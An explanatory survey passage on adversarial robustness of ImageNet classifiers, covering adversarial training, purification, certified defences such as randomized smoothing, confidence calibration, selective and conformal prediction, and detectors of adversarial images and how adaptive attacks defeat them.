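Liu and colleagues' Swin-L scored higher on a random sample of 1,000 validation photographs than on RobustBench, with 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, reran the test on the same photographs and confirmed both figures. The robust accuracy is 2.7 points above RobustBench's, but the standard error for a sample of 1,000 is about 1.5 points, so chance could explain the difference.

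The highest robust accuracy, 71.0%, comes from a model outside that list, a very large vision transformer called ViT-g. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained it on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a huge collection of web images. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, and its robust accuracy is 11.4 points above the earlier record, which matches Swin-L's 59.6%.

To reduce the computation, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on pictures of 84 × 84 pixels, which have about a seventh as many pixels as the usual 224 × 224. They finished with shorter periods of training at 224 × 224 and 336 × 336. The network processed about 5.1 billion small pictures, 4,000 times the number in ImageNet's training set. These contain as many pixels as about 560 passes through that set at 224 × 224.

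Other researchers have generated synthetic images to get more training data. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts had brought limited improvements on ImageNet. In their own experiments, the loss began to oscillate during training, which led to overfitting, and they had to develop ways to control it.

A better attack could lower all these robust accuracies. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined attacks that search for the smallest successful change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, their combinations were at least as effective as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defended models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Varying the budget ε also moved all ten ImageNet models by at least two places in the ranking.

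Robustness under one norm does not guarantee robustness under another. Wang and colleagues' network keeps 70.4% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack, but 46.7% under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

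### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy, but seldom how accurate an ordinary classifier would have been. Bunzel calculated this for the 30 robust ImageNet models in RobustBench. The robust models average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy.

| Compared with | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best ordinary classifier, CoCa, at 91.0% | −17.9 points |
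| The median ordinary classifier, at 82.6% | −9.5 points |
| The same design with ordinary training | −8.5 points |

Adversarial training explains only part of the gap between the first and last rows, because CoCa is also a much larger network and was trained on far more pictures than most of the robust models, 29 of which used no extra training data. With ordinary training, the robust models' designs would average about 81.6%, which is 9.4 points below CoCa. Adversarial training accounts for the other 8.5 points of the gap.

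The last comparison is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, although the effect varies widely. One robust model was 20.5 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, and another was 0.4 points more accurate. Some of the ordinary models' figures come from older training recipes, and newer recipes would raise them and widen the gap.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* provides a more controlled comparison because it reports results for the same three XCiT networks under both kinds of training. Their accuracy was 80.4% to 82.7% with ordinary training and 72.3% to 74.0% with adversarial training, a loss of 8 to 9 points.

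The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. According to Bunzel, new robust models averaged 62.6% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024. Wang and colleagues' network, which is not among the 30, scores only 7.1 points below CoCa and is above the median ordinary classifier. Its vast training set makes it hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from adversarial training.

A defender can also combine two networks. RobustBench lists a combination of an ordinary ConvNeXt V2 and a robust Swin-L with 81.5% clean accuracy and 58.5% robust accuracy. That is 2.6 points higher than Liu and colleagues' Swin-L on clean images and about one point lower under attack. *Generalist++* reports smaller gains for ResNet-50, with clean accuracy rising from 64.0% to 65.5% and robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

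Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that a share q of a system's images are adversarial, with changes of up to 4/255, and that every attack on an undefended classifier succeeds. CoCa would then classify 91.0 × (1 − q) percent of the images correctly, and the Swin-L 78.9 × (1 − q) + 59.6 × q percent. The Swin-L does better than CoCa once q exceeds about 17%. For Wang and colleagues' network, the threshold is about 9%.

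Few systems receive that many adversarial images, but this calculation treats all errors as equally serious. Attackers choose the images they most want misclassified, so a content filter might need a robust classifier even if only one upload in a thousand is an attack.

Adversarial training can also make other kinds of error more common. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on most of their test sets of unfamiliar pictures, such as those with new viewpoints or artistic styles. In a CIFAR-10 test by Croce and colleagues, for example, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three robust networks correctly classified 22.0% to 38.8%. However, adversarial training improved average accuracy across all the kinds of damage in that test.

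### Robust classifiers and human judgement

Changes of 4/255 do not fool people, so robust classifiers might judge pictures more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed.

They started with four robust networks: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For each pair, they assigned a different class to each network, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. They then searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, for a picture x that made this quantity small:

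−log p₁(lion | x) − log p₂(race car | x)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two networks. The sum is close to zero only if the first network is almost certain of "lion" and the second of "race car". Eight classes, six pairs of networks and three pictures per combination gave 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them by choosing between the two classes, so every image had ten judgements.

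On images designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. By comparison, the majority vote of the other nine people who saw an image matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The design of the test partly explains these figures. The two networks always disagree, so a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other, and the average over all four had to be about 50%. No network stood out, which is informative because a network that divided the classes as people do could have scored about 86%, and the others would then have scored below 50%.

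This restriction does not apply to results from networks that were not used to make the images. Seventeen other robust models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not match people significantly better.

Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary classifiers, so their study cannot show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgement. It also does not contradict the robust accuracies above, because adversarial training only requires stable answers for images close to real photographs, and BigGAN's images could be much farther away.

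### Defences that hide their errors

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless without fixing the errors. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the image. Values of 123 and 124 both become 120, so raising 123 to 124 has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising 123 to 126, which is within a budget of 4, changes the rounded value from 120 to 130. The rounding has turned a change of 3 into a change of 10, which helps the attacker. An attacker can find such changes by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding and then testing the result on the real system.

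An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Talluri reports that Athalye and colleagues used such attacks in 2018 to break seven defences from a single conference. Later defenders tried adaptive attacks on their own systems before publishing, but Croce and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues still broke many of these defences in 2020 with new ones.

RobustBench therefore excludes three kinds of defence that tend to make gradient attacks harder without removing many errors:

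- **Zero gradients.** Rounding is an example.
- **Random steps.** If a system changes each image at random, a single gradient is unreliable. Attackers often average the gradient over many random versions, but this does not always work well enough.
- **Optimisation while classifying.** Some defences run a search of their own on each image, and calculating a gradient through the whole search is difficult or very expensive.

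Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could bias the ranking, because some excluded defences might work, but they prefer a narrower list with reliable figures.

Even the permitted defences can be less robust than first reported. MeanSparse modifies a robust network after training by removing small variations in its features. Bunzel lists a MeanSparse version of Swin-L with a robust accuracy of 62.12%, higher than the 59.56% of Liu and colleagues' model. RobustBench lowers its figures when a stronger attack succeeds, and it now gives the MeanSparse model 58.92%, which is below Liu and colleagues' result. RobustBench also reports that an adaptive attack reduced the best MeanSparse result on CIFAR-10 from 75.28% to 73.10%. Both corrections are small compared with the accuracy that the earlier defences lost.

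### Cleaning the image first

Another approach leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the attacker's changes from the image. The most prominent version uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that starts with noise and removes it in many small steps. It works in three stages:

1. Add random noise to the image, enough to drown the attacker's much smaller changes.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step.
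3. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

Diffusion-based purification is attractive because the classifier needs no retraining. Adding more noise hides more of the attack but also more of the picture.

Purification is hard to test because it is random and because an attacker has to calculate the gradient through a long chain of denoising steps. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests had used incorrect gradients and too few random trials. Once they corrected both problems, the defence's robustness collapsed, even when it cleaned an image several times and took a majority vote. A second team independently reached the same conclusion.

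The number of trials matters because an attacker can often submit the same image again. Suppose a classifier with purified inputs gets a certain adversarial image right 80% of the time. The defence will probably pass a test with one trial, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one wrong answer.

Talluri recommends at least 50 random trials per image but still considers evaluating such defences an unsolved problem in the field. Purification may provide some protection, especially against attackers who do not know about it, but high robust accuracies reported before these corrections are unreliable. RobustBench's rules also exclude purification, so there is no standard figure to compare with the 71.0% from adversarial training.

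### Proving robustness with noise

Randomized smoothing also adds noise to the image, but it comes with a proof that covers every attack within a certain distance. Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2019. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier. For an image x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x.

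Suppose f answers "whippet" for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. An attacker moves the image by a distance r in the ℓ2 norm. The smoothed classifier is safe if "whippet" still has more than half of the noisy copies after the move. The proof considers the worst classifier that fits these facts:

1. Moving the image makes some noisy pictures more likely and others less likely. For a picture that lies a distance t from x in the direction of the move, the probability changes by a factor of exp(rt/σ² − r²/2σ²).
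2. This factor is smallest for pictures that lie farthest back, against the direction of the move. In the worst case, f therefore answers "whippet" on exactly those pictures and nowhere else.
3. They form a half-space, containing every picture with t below σΦ⁻¹(p). It has to end there because its probability before the move is p.
4. After the move, the noise is centred a distance r farther forward, so the probability of the half-space falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
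5. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

This is the half-space formula that the previous section used to estimate the distance to an ordinary classifier's nearest error, with p = 1 − μ. For the smoothed classifier, the formula gives a distance within which the answer is guaranteed not to change, whatever shape the errors of f have.

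With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. A change of 4/255 in every colour value has an ℓ2 length of 6.1, more than five times R. The certificate covers a change of 4/255 in about 5,500 of the 150,528 values, but not a change of 1/255 in all of them, which has a length of 1.52.

Raising p or σ would not easily close this gap. To certify a radius of 6.1 with σ = 0.5, the classifier would have to misclassify fewer than one in 10³³ noisy copies. To certify the same radius with p = 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.6, more than twice the range from black to white, and little of the picture would remain visible.

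### What a certificate costs

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so testers estimate it from random samples. The experiments in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph for a first estimate and 10,000 for the certificate, and allowed a 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong. To stay within that limit, the tester must use an estimate of p lower than the share observed in the sample. If the classifier assigns 9,900 of the 10,000 copies to the same class, the certified radius with σ = 0.5 is about 1.11, instead of the 1.16 that p = 0.99 would give.

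Sampling also limits the radius, even for the easiest photograph. If all 10,000 copies agree, the tester can conclude only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius to about 1.9.

Certifying 500 photographs this way takes about 5 million runs of the classifier, enough to test it 100 times on the whole validation set. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that the amount of computation and the small risk of a false certificate make smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute.

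An ordinary classifier works poorly with smoothing because it misclassifies too many noisy images. Developers can add noise to the training images or remove the noise before classification. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* combines a diffusion model with BEiT, a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. Unlike purification's defence, the certificate does not depend on whether an attack can find the right gradient, because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as a single function, f.

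Methods that improve certified accuracy can reduce clean accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) compares cleaning each noisy image once with cleaning it five times and taking a vote. Voting made the answers on easy photographs more consistent, which raised p and certified accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy.

### Proofs without sampling

Other methods give certificates that don't depend on chance. Melis and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest values each number in the network could take. Suppose a network calculates 2a − 3b, and the attacker can set a anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. The next layer takes this interval as its input, and the process repeats up to the final scores. If the right class's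 lowest score is above every other class's highest score, no attack within the budget can succeed.

The intervals are usually wider than necessary because the method ignores how the numbers depend on each other. For example, a − a is always zero, but if a can vary across a range of 0.2, treating the two terms separately gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. The extra width grows from layer to layer, so an ordinary network may be robust and still fail the test. Including the intervals in the training loss can reduce the problem, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

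*LipNeXt* limits how fast a classifier's scores can change as the image changes. If the right class leads by enough, this limit proves that small changes to the image cannot put another class ahead. The paper extends this approach to networks with billions of weights.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that a classifier gets right with a certificate of at least that radius. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit. Croce and colleagues note that the lower limit is often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification.

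### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy on ImageNet under the ℓ2 norm than earlier methods based on diffusion models, especially at large radii. Its method also needs much less computation because it trains one network to handle noisy images directly.

The highest recent figures are for the ℓ1 norm. Wizwand's *Certified Robustness on ImageNet*, a table of published results, lists 71.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 for Laplace-bridged smoothing, a method from April 2026. The method's accuracy falls to 49.9% at the largest radius listed.

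*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a calculation that treats the network as linear near each image, which makes certification almost ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, the method certifies 81.0% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The proof for ordinary smoothing works for any classifier, but a certificate that relies on a linear approximation may be less secure if the network's scores bend sharply within the range of the noise.

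The 71.6% applies to a very different attacker from the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues' network keeps under AutoAttack. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 0.5 can change 31 colour values by 4/255, while one with the usual ℓ∞ limit can change every value in the image by that amount.

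## Detecting mistakes and detecting attacks

The strongest defended classifier still gets 29% of photographs wrong under attack, and the best ordinary classifiers miss the listed class on about 9% of unaltered photographs. In both cases the classifier outputs a class name that looks the same whether it is right or wrong. If some errors will always remain, it helps to know which answers to distrust, so that a person or a slower program can check them. Detection works fairly well for ordinary mistakes, but poorly against attackers who know how the detection method works.

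### The probability of the top class

Classifiers often "fail silently" because they give some wrong answers with high confidence, according to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The paper's baseline for detecting mistakes uses the softmax probability of the chosen class, which every classifier already produces. For example, a system could accept the label "whippet" at 99% and send the label "desk" at 41% to a person to check.

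The probability a classifier assigns to its answer is often a misleading estimate of the chance that the answer is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a network's wrong answers had an average probability of 80%. Right answers usually had even higher probabilities, though, so ranking answers by probability can still help separate right answers from wrong ones.

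The usual measure of this order is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

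Suppose a classifier classifies ten images. Its seven right answers have confidences of 99%, 97%, 95%, 90%, 78%, 70% and 45%, and its three wrong answers have confidences of 84%, 61% and 30%. There are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or about 81%.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is

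ECE = Σ (nⱼ / n) × |accuracyⱼ − confidenceⱼ|, summed over the groups j

where nⱼ is the number of answers in group j and n is the total. In the example, the five most confident answers have an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 13 points. The other five have 56.8% and 60%, a gap of 3.2 points. The ECE is therefore 8.1 points.

A well-calibrated model doesn't necessarily give its correct predictions higher confidence than its mistakes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an investor avoid the 5% of predictions that are wrong. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 60% when it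 is right and 40% when it is wrong, so an investor who ignores the predictions it makes with 40% confidence would never lose money.

The simplest way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's scores by a constant T before softmax. Developers choose T using labelled images left out of training. In the earlier computer mouse example, T = 0.5 would raise the probability of "desk" from 41% to 66%. Scaling never changes the chosen class, so accuracy stays the same.

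Hao and colleagues chose the temperature T for EVA-02 on half of the ImageNet validation set and tested it on the other half, where the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.26 to 0.03. EVA-02 is right about 90% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most about 0.10 of the original 0.26, and the model must have been mostly underconfident before scaling.

Temperature scaling can also change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose that on one image the logits of two dog breeds differ by 1 and every other class is far behind, while on another image the top logit is 7.5 above each of the other 999. At T = 1, the top probabilities are 73% for the first image and 64% for the second. At T = 0.5, they are 88% and 99.97%, so the second image ranks higher. The ranking at T = 0.5 is more useful if most mistakes are confusions between two similar classes. This may be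 why Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC as well as calibration, especially when the chosen T was below 1.

### Declining to answer

In selective classification, the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of images it answers. The table shows how coverage and error change with the threshold for the ten answers above.

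| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Mistakes | Error on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 40% | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 50% | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 65% | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 80% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | 40% | 0 | 0% |

A risk–coverage curve plots error against coverage. Raising the threshold does not steadily reduce the error here, because it sometimes removes a correct answer and leaves a confident mistake.

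A threshold that works on one set of images may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a way to choose one with a guarantee:

1. Choose a target error, such as 2%, and an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails, such as 0.1%.
2. Run the trained classifier on new labelled images and sort them by confidence.
3. Try a threshold in the middle of the list. Count the answers above it (m) and the mistakes among them (k), and calculate an upper limit b on the true error.
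4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more images. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat, halving the range each time.

With 25,000 images, the search takes 15 steps. Each step is another chance to be misled by luck, so each gets only a fifteenth of δ. The limit b is the solution of

Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ / 15, summed over j = 0 to k

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from m. The left side is the probability of making k or fewer mistakes if the true error were b. Even 1,000 answers without a mistake would show only that the error is below about 0.96%.

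Geifman and El-Yaniv chose thresholds for ResNet-50 on half of the ImageNet validation set and measured coverage on the other half. A dash means they did not report the result.

| Error limit, with 99.9% confidence | Coverage, top-1 | Coverage, top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 38.1% |
| 2% | 25.9% | 59.4% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 65.0% | – |
| 20% | 86.8% | – |

With an error limit of 2%, the system had a top-5 error of 1.89% on the test images it answered, but it declined about 40% of the photographs. When it was allowed only one guess per photograph, it declined about three quarters under the same limit. Better classifiers have since reduced the need to decline photographs. Florence, for example, has a top-5 error below 1% without declining any.

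The guarantee applies to the average error on answered images, so the error may be much higher on some kinds of photograph. It also requires new images to come from the same source as those used to choose the threshold.

### Which classifiers know when they are wrong

Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers, and a large vision transformer had the best AUROC, 88.5%. One vision transformer was 95% accurate on the 80% of photographs with the highest confidence and 99% accurate on the top 47%. No other kind of network reached 99% accuracy on more than 30% of the photographs.

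A more accurate classifier can be worse at detecting its own mistakes. EfficientNet-V2-XL had a higher overall accuracy than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small vision transformer. But ViT-B/32-SAM was more than 95% accurate whenever it classified fewer than half of the photographs. EfficientNet-V2-XL never reached 95%, however few it classified, because too many of its mistakes were among its most confident predictions.

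Galil and colleagues could not explain why some vision transformers did so well. Vision transformers trained with other recipes did worse, even with similar amounts of data. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, helped more than any other training method. It improved both AUROC and calibration, even when the imitated network was much worse on both. Accuracy had almost no correlation with calibration across all the models, although the two were often strongly correlated, positively or negatively, within a single family of designs.

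Monte Carlo dropout, a more elaborate confidence measure, did worse than the softmax probability. It runs a network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests, a system that answered 60% of ImageNet photographs had a top-1 error of 10% when it used the softmax probability to choose which to answer, and more than 20% when it used dropout. Galil and colleagues also found that dropout consistently worsened the ranking of predictions by confidence.

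Hesse and colleagues found that larger training sets improved calibration among their 326 models, while adversarial training tended to worsen it. A classifier trained to resist attacks may therefore give less reliable confidence scores on ordinary photographs.

Confidence is also less useful on damaged photographs. Hao and colleagues used it to decide which photographs a small classifier should label and which it should pass to a larger one. They scored the method by how much of the larger classifier's advantage it kept, with random choice scoring 0.5. The method scored 0.80 on ordinary photographs, 0.64 on those with severe noise and 0.54 on those with severe fog.

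### Lists that vary in length

When a classifier gives two dog breeds similar scores, it can output both instead of giving no answer. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a list of classes, like the five guesses in a top-5 test, but the list is short for easy images and long for hard ones. Coverage is the share of images whose true class is on the list.

The method needs n labelled images that the network did not see in training, called the calibration set. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

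1. For each calibration image, calculate the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave the true class. A high score means that the label surprised the network.
2. Choose the permitted share of misses, α. For 95% coverage, α is 0.05.
3. Sort the scores from low to high, and let q be the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new image, list every class with 1 − p ≤ q.

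With 999 calibration images and α = 0.05, q is the 950th score. If q is 0.92, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 8%. For the photograph of the computer mouse, the list would be "desk", "computer keyboard" and "computer mouse". For a clear picture with 97% for "whippet", the list would contain only that class.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score for the true class is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores. The probability that it is among the lowest k is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument requires no assumptions about the network, so the guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, although its lists will be long.

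The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, gives the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. With 999 calibration images, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.7 percentage points. Boman also stresses that nobody can state the probability that any one list contains the true class.

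### How long the lists are

The length of the lists depends on the classifier and on how the method scores each class. One popular rule, APS, adds up class probabilities, starting with the most likely class, until the total reaches a calibrated limit. It works poorly with 1,000 classes because hundreds of tiny, unreliable probabilities can affect the total. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAPS, which limits this effect by adding a penalty for classes far down the order. At 90% coverage with ResNet-152, lists averaged 10.4 classes under APS and 2.11 under RAPS. Lists of nearly fixed length averaged 2.63 classes at the same coverage.

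A user may care more about how often the list has a single class than about its average length. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed a rule called SOCOP that balances the two. The table gives their results at 95% coverage.

| Scoring rule | ResNet-152, average length | ResNet-152, more than one class | ViT-H/14, average length | ViT-H/14, more than one class |
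|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 3.16 | 60.3% | 1.38 | 31.4% |
| Simple rule, 1 − p | 2.27 | 46.6% | 1.29 | 22.4% |
| SOCOP | 2.48 | 37.0% | 1.36 | 17.5% |
| Fewest lists with more than one class | 249 | 24.9% | 136 | 13.5% |

The last rule either names one class or lists all 1,000, which shows why aiming only for single answers is a mistake. The choice of classifier matters more than the choice among the first three rules. With ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, more than three quarters of the simple rule's lists contain at most one class.

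*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) adds a quantity called energy to several scoring rules. Adding it to the rule that gave the shortest lists cut the average length from 9.57 to 7.41 classes for ResNet-34, but only from 2.87 to 2.83 for ResNet-152, a better classifier with less to gain.

A method that favors short lists can meet its overall coverage target but still cover hard images poorly. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested RAPS with a heavy penalty on long lists and a 90% coverage target. Lists with at most one class contained the true class 93% of the time, but lists with four to six classes contained it only 83% of the time. A light penalty made coverage more even but allowed much longer lists.

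The lists also grow when the photographs become harder. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-152 needed 5.69 classes on average for 90% coverage, compared with 2.11 on the original photographs. Angelopoulos and colleagues recalibrated the method on the new photographs. The guarantee would not have applied with the old calibration.

### What faulty labels do to these results

All these tests use the original ImageNet labels, many of which are wrong. If a classifier confidently gives the right answer for a mislabelled photograph, the test counts that answer as a confident mistake. Hao and colleagues used disagreements between classifiers and labels to find faulty labels. When two strong classifiers both predicted a different label from the original, human checkers were more likely to find the original wrong if the classifiers were confident. Many of the most confident apparent mistakes are therefore probably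 not mistakes.

Classifiers' low confidence in a label is almost as good a sign that the label is wrong as their disagreement with it. Guo ranked the validation photographs by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave the original label. Among the lowest-ranked photographs, 58% had a wrong label, compared with 61% in an equally large group where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label.

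Faulty labels could greatly lower the measured AUROC. Suppose that half of a classifier's apparent mistakes are really right answers, with the same confidences as its other right answers. Confidence can't separate these two groups, so the AUROC for that half is 50%. If the AUROC for the real mistakes is 95%, the measured value is the average, 72.5%. Even perfect detection of real mistakes would raise it only to 75%. The best classifier in Galil and colleagues' comparison reached 88.5%, so photographs with faulty labels must either make up less than half of its apparent mistakes or tend to get lower confidences too. Lower confidences are plausible, since many of these photographs show several objects or something that doesn't belong to any ImageNet class.

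Faulty labels also make some wrong answers count as right, because classifiers often repeat a wrong label. A detector that correctly flagged such an answer as a mistake would lose credit.

Conformal prediction has the same fault because it uses the labels for calibration. Guo reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong when judged by ReImageNet. If the prediction lists cover 95% of the original labels, they miss only 5%, so the lists for at least about 6% of photographs must include a wrong label.

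### Why confidence fails against attackers

An attacker can choose the confidence of a mistake as well as the wrong class. The attacks described earlier can continue after the wrong class has taken the lead, and the attacker can require a lead of any size. If the wrong class leads every other class by 12 points, its softmax probability is at least

1 / (1 + 999 × e⁻¹²) ≈ 99.4%

and a system that accepts answers above 99% will accept it. A larger lead may require a larger change to the image, but undefended classifiers usually leave the attacker plenty of room within a budget of 4/255. An attacker could also make right answers look doubtful, so that a selective system declines to answer.

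The guarantees of selective classification and conformal prediction do not hold for an attacker's images either, because both require new images to come from the same source as the calibration images.

### Detectors of adversarial images

Some detectors look for signs of an attack in the network's internal activity, meaning the values its layers compute. The developer records a layer's typical activity for ordinary images of each class, and the detector raises an alarm if a new image's activity is unusual for the class the network chose. For example, an adversarial image of a dog that the network classifies as an ostrich may produce activity unlike that produced by real images of ostriches.

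Other detectors compare the network's answer before and after a simple change to the image, such as blurring or using fewer colours. The network should still label a real ostrich as an ostrich after slight blurring, while a finely tuned perturbation may stop working. Kurakin and colleagues' tests, described earlier, give some support for this, because blur, noise and JPEG compression often restored the right answer for images made by iterative attacks.

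A developer can also train a second classifier to separate ordinary images from adversarial ones. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) tested such a detector on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* The detector uses a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and looks for patterns of unusual strength. One version examines only the image, and the other examines activity inside the attacked network.

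The table shows the share of adversarial images that each version missed and the share of ordinary images that it wrongly flagged (the false-alarm rate). The false-alarm rates are calculated for equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images from the detectors' published F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error.

| Attack | Image only, missed | Image only, false alarms | Internal activity, missed | Internal activity, false alarms |
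|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0.7% |
| PGD | 4.3% | 36% | 0% | 0.7% |
| AutoAttack | 4.3% | 39% | 0% | 0.7% |
| DeepFool | 48.3% | 52% | 52.7% | 47% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 46.0% | 54% | 58.3% | 42% |

The version that uses internal activity is almost perfect against the first three attacks. Against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, neither version does better than chance. These two attacks search for the smallest change that causes a mistake, so they leave weaker traces than AutoAttack, which had a budget of 8/255, twice the usual budget for ImageNet.

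Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong and that its images are too easy to detect for it to be a good benchmark. However, AutoAttack's designers never meant it to avoid detection. An attacker who faces a detector can switch to a method that produces images that are harder to detect, and all the attacks in the table fooled the undefended network on essentially every image.

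### Attacks on the detector itself

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack defeat this detector without any knowledge of it. An adaptive attacker can do better by including the detector in the objective. For a detector that raises an alarm when its score D exceeds a threshold t, the attacker can minimise

max(z_y − highest wrong score, −κ) + c × max(D(x′) − t, 0)

while keeping x′ within the budget. The first term makes a wrong class lead by κ, and the second lowers the detector's score until the alarm stops. The constant c sets the balance between them. If the detector compares answers before and after blurring, the attacker can instead require the same wrong answer for both versions. A detector that blocks the gradient is open to the same workarounds as a defence that relies on gradient masking.

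Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Many missed attacks even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. By designing an attack objective for each detector, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten, with and without access to the model's weights. The detectors therefore relied on signs left by particular attacks that were not designed to avoid them, and adversarial images need not have those signs.

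*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) argues that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier. This argument applies to detectors in general, whereas defeating ten detectors does not prove that an eleventh would fail.

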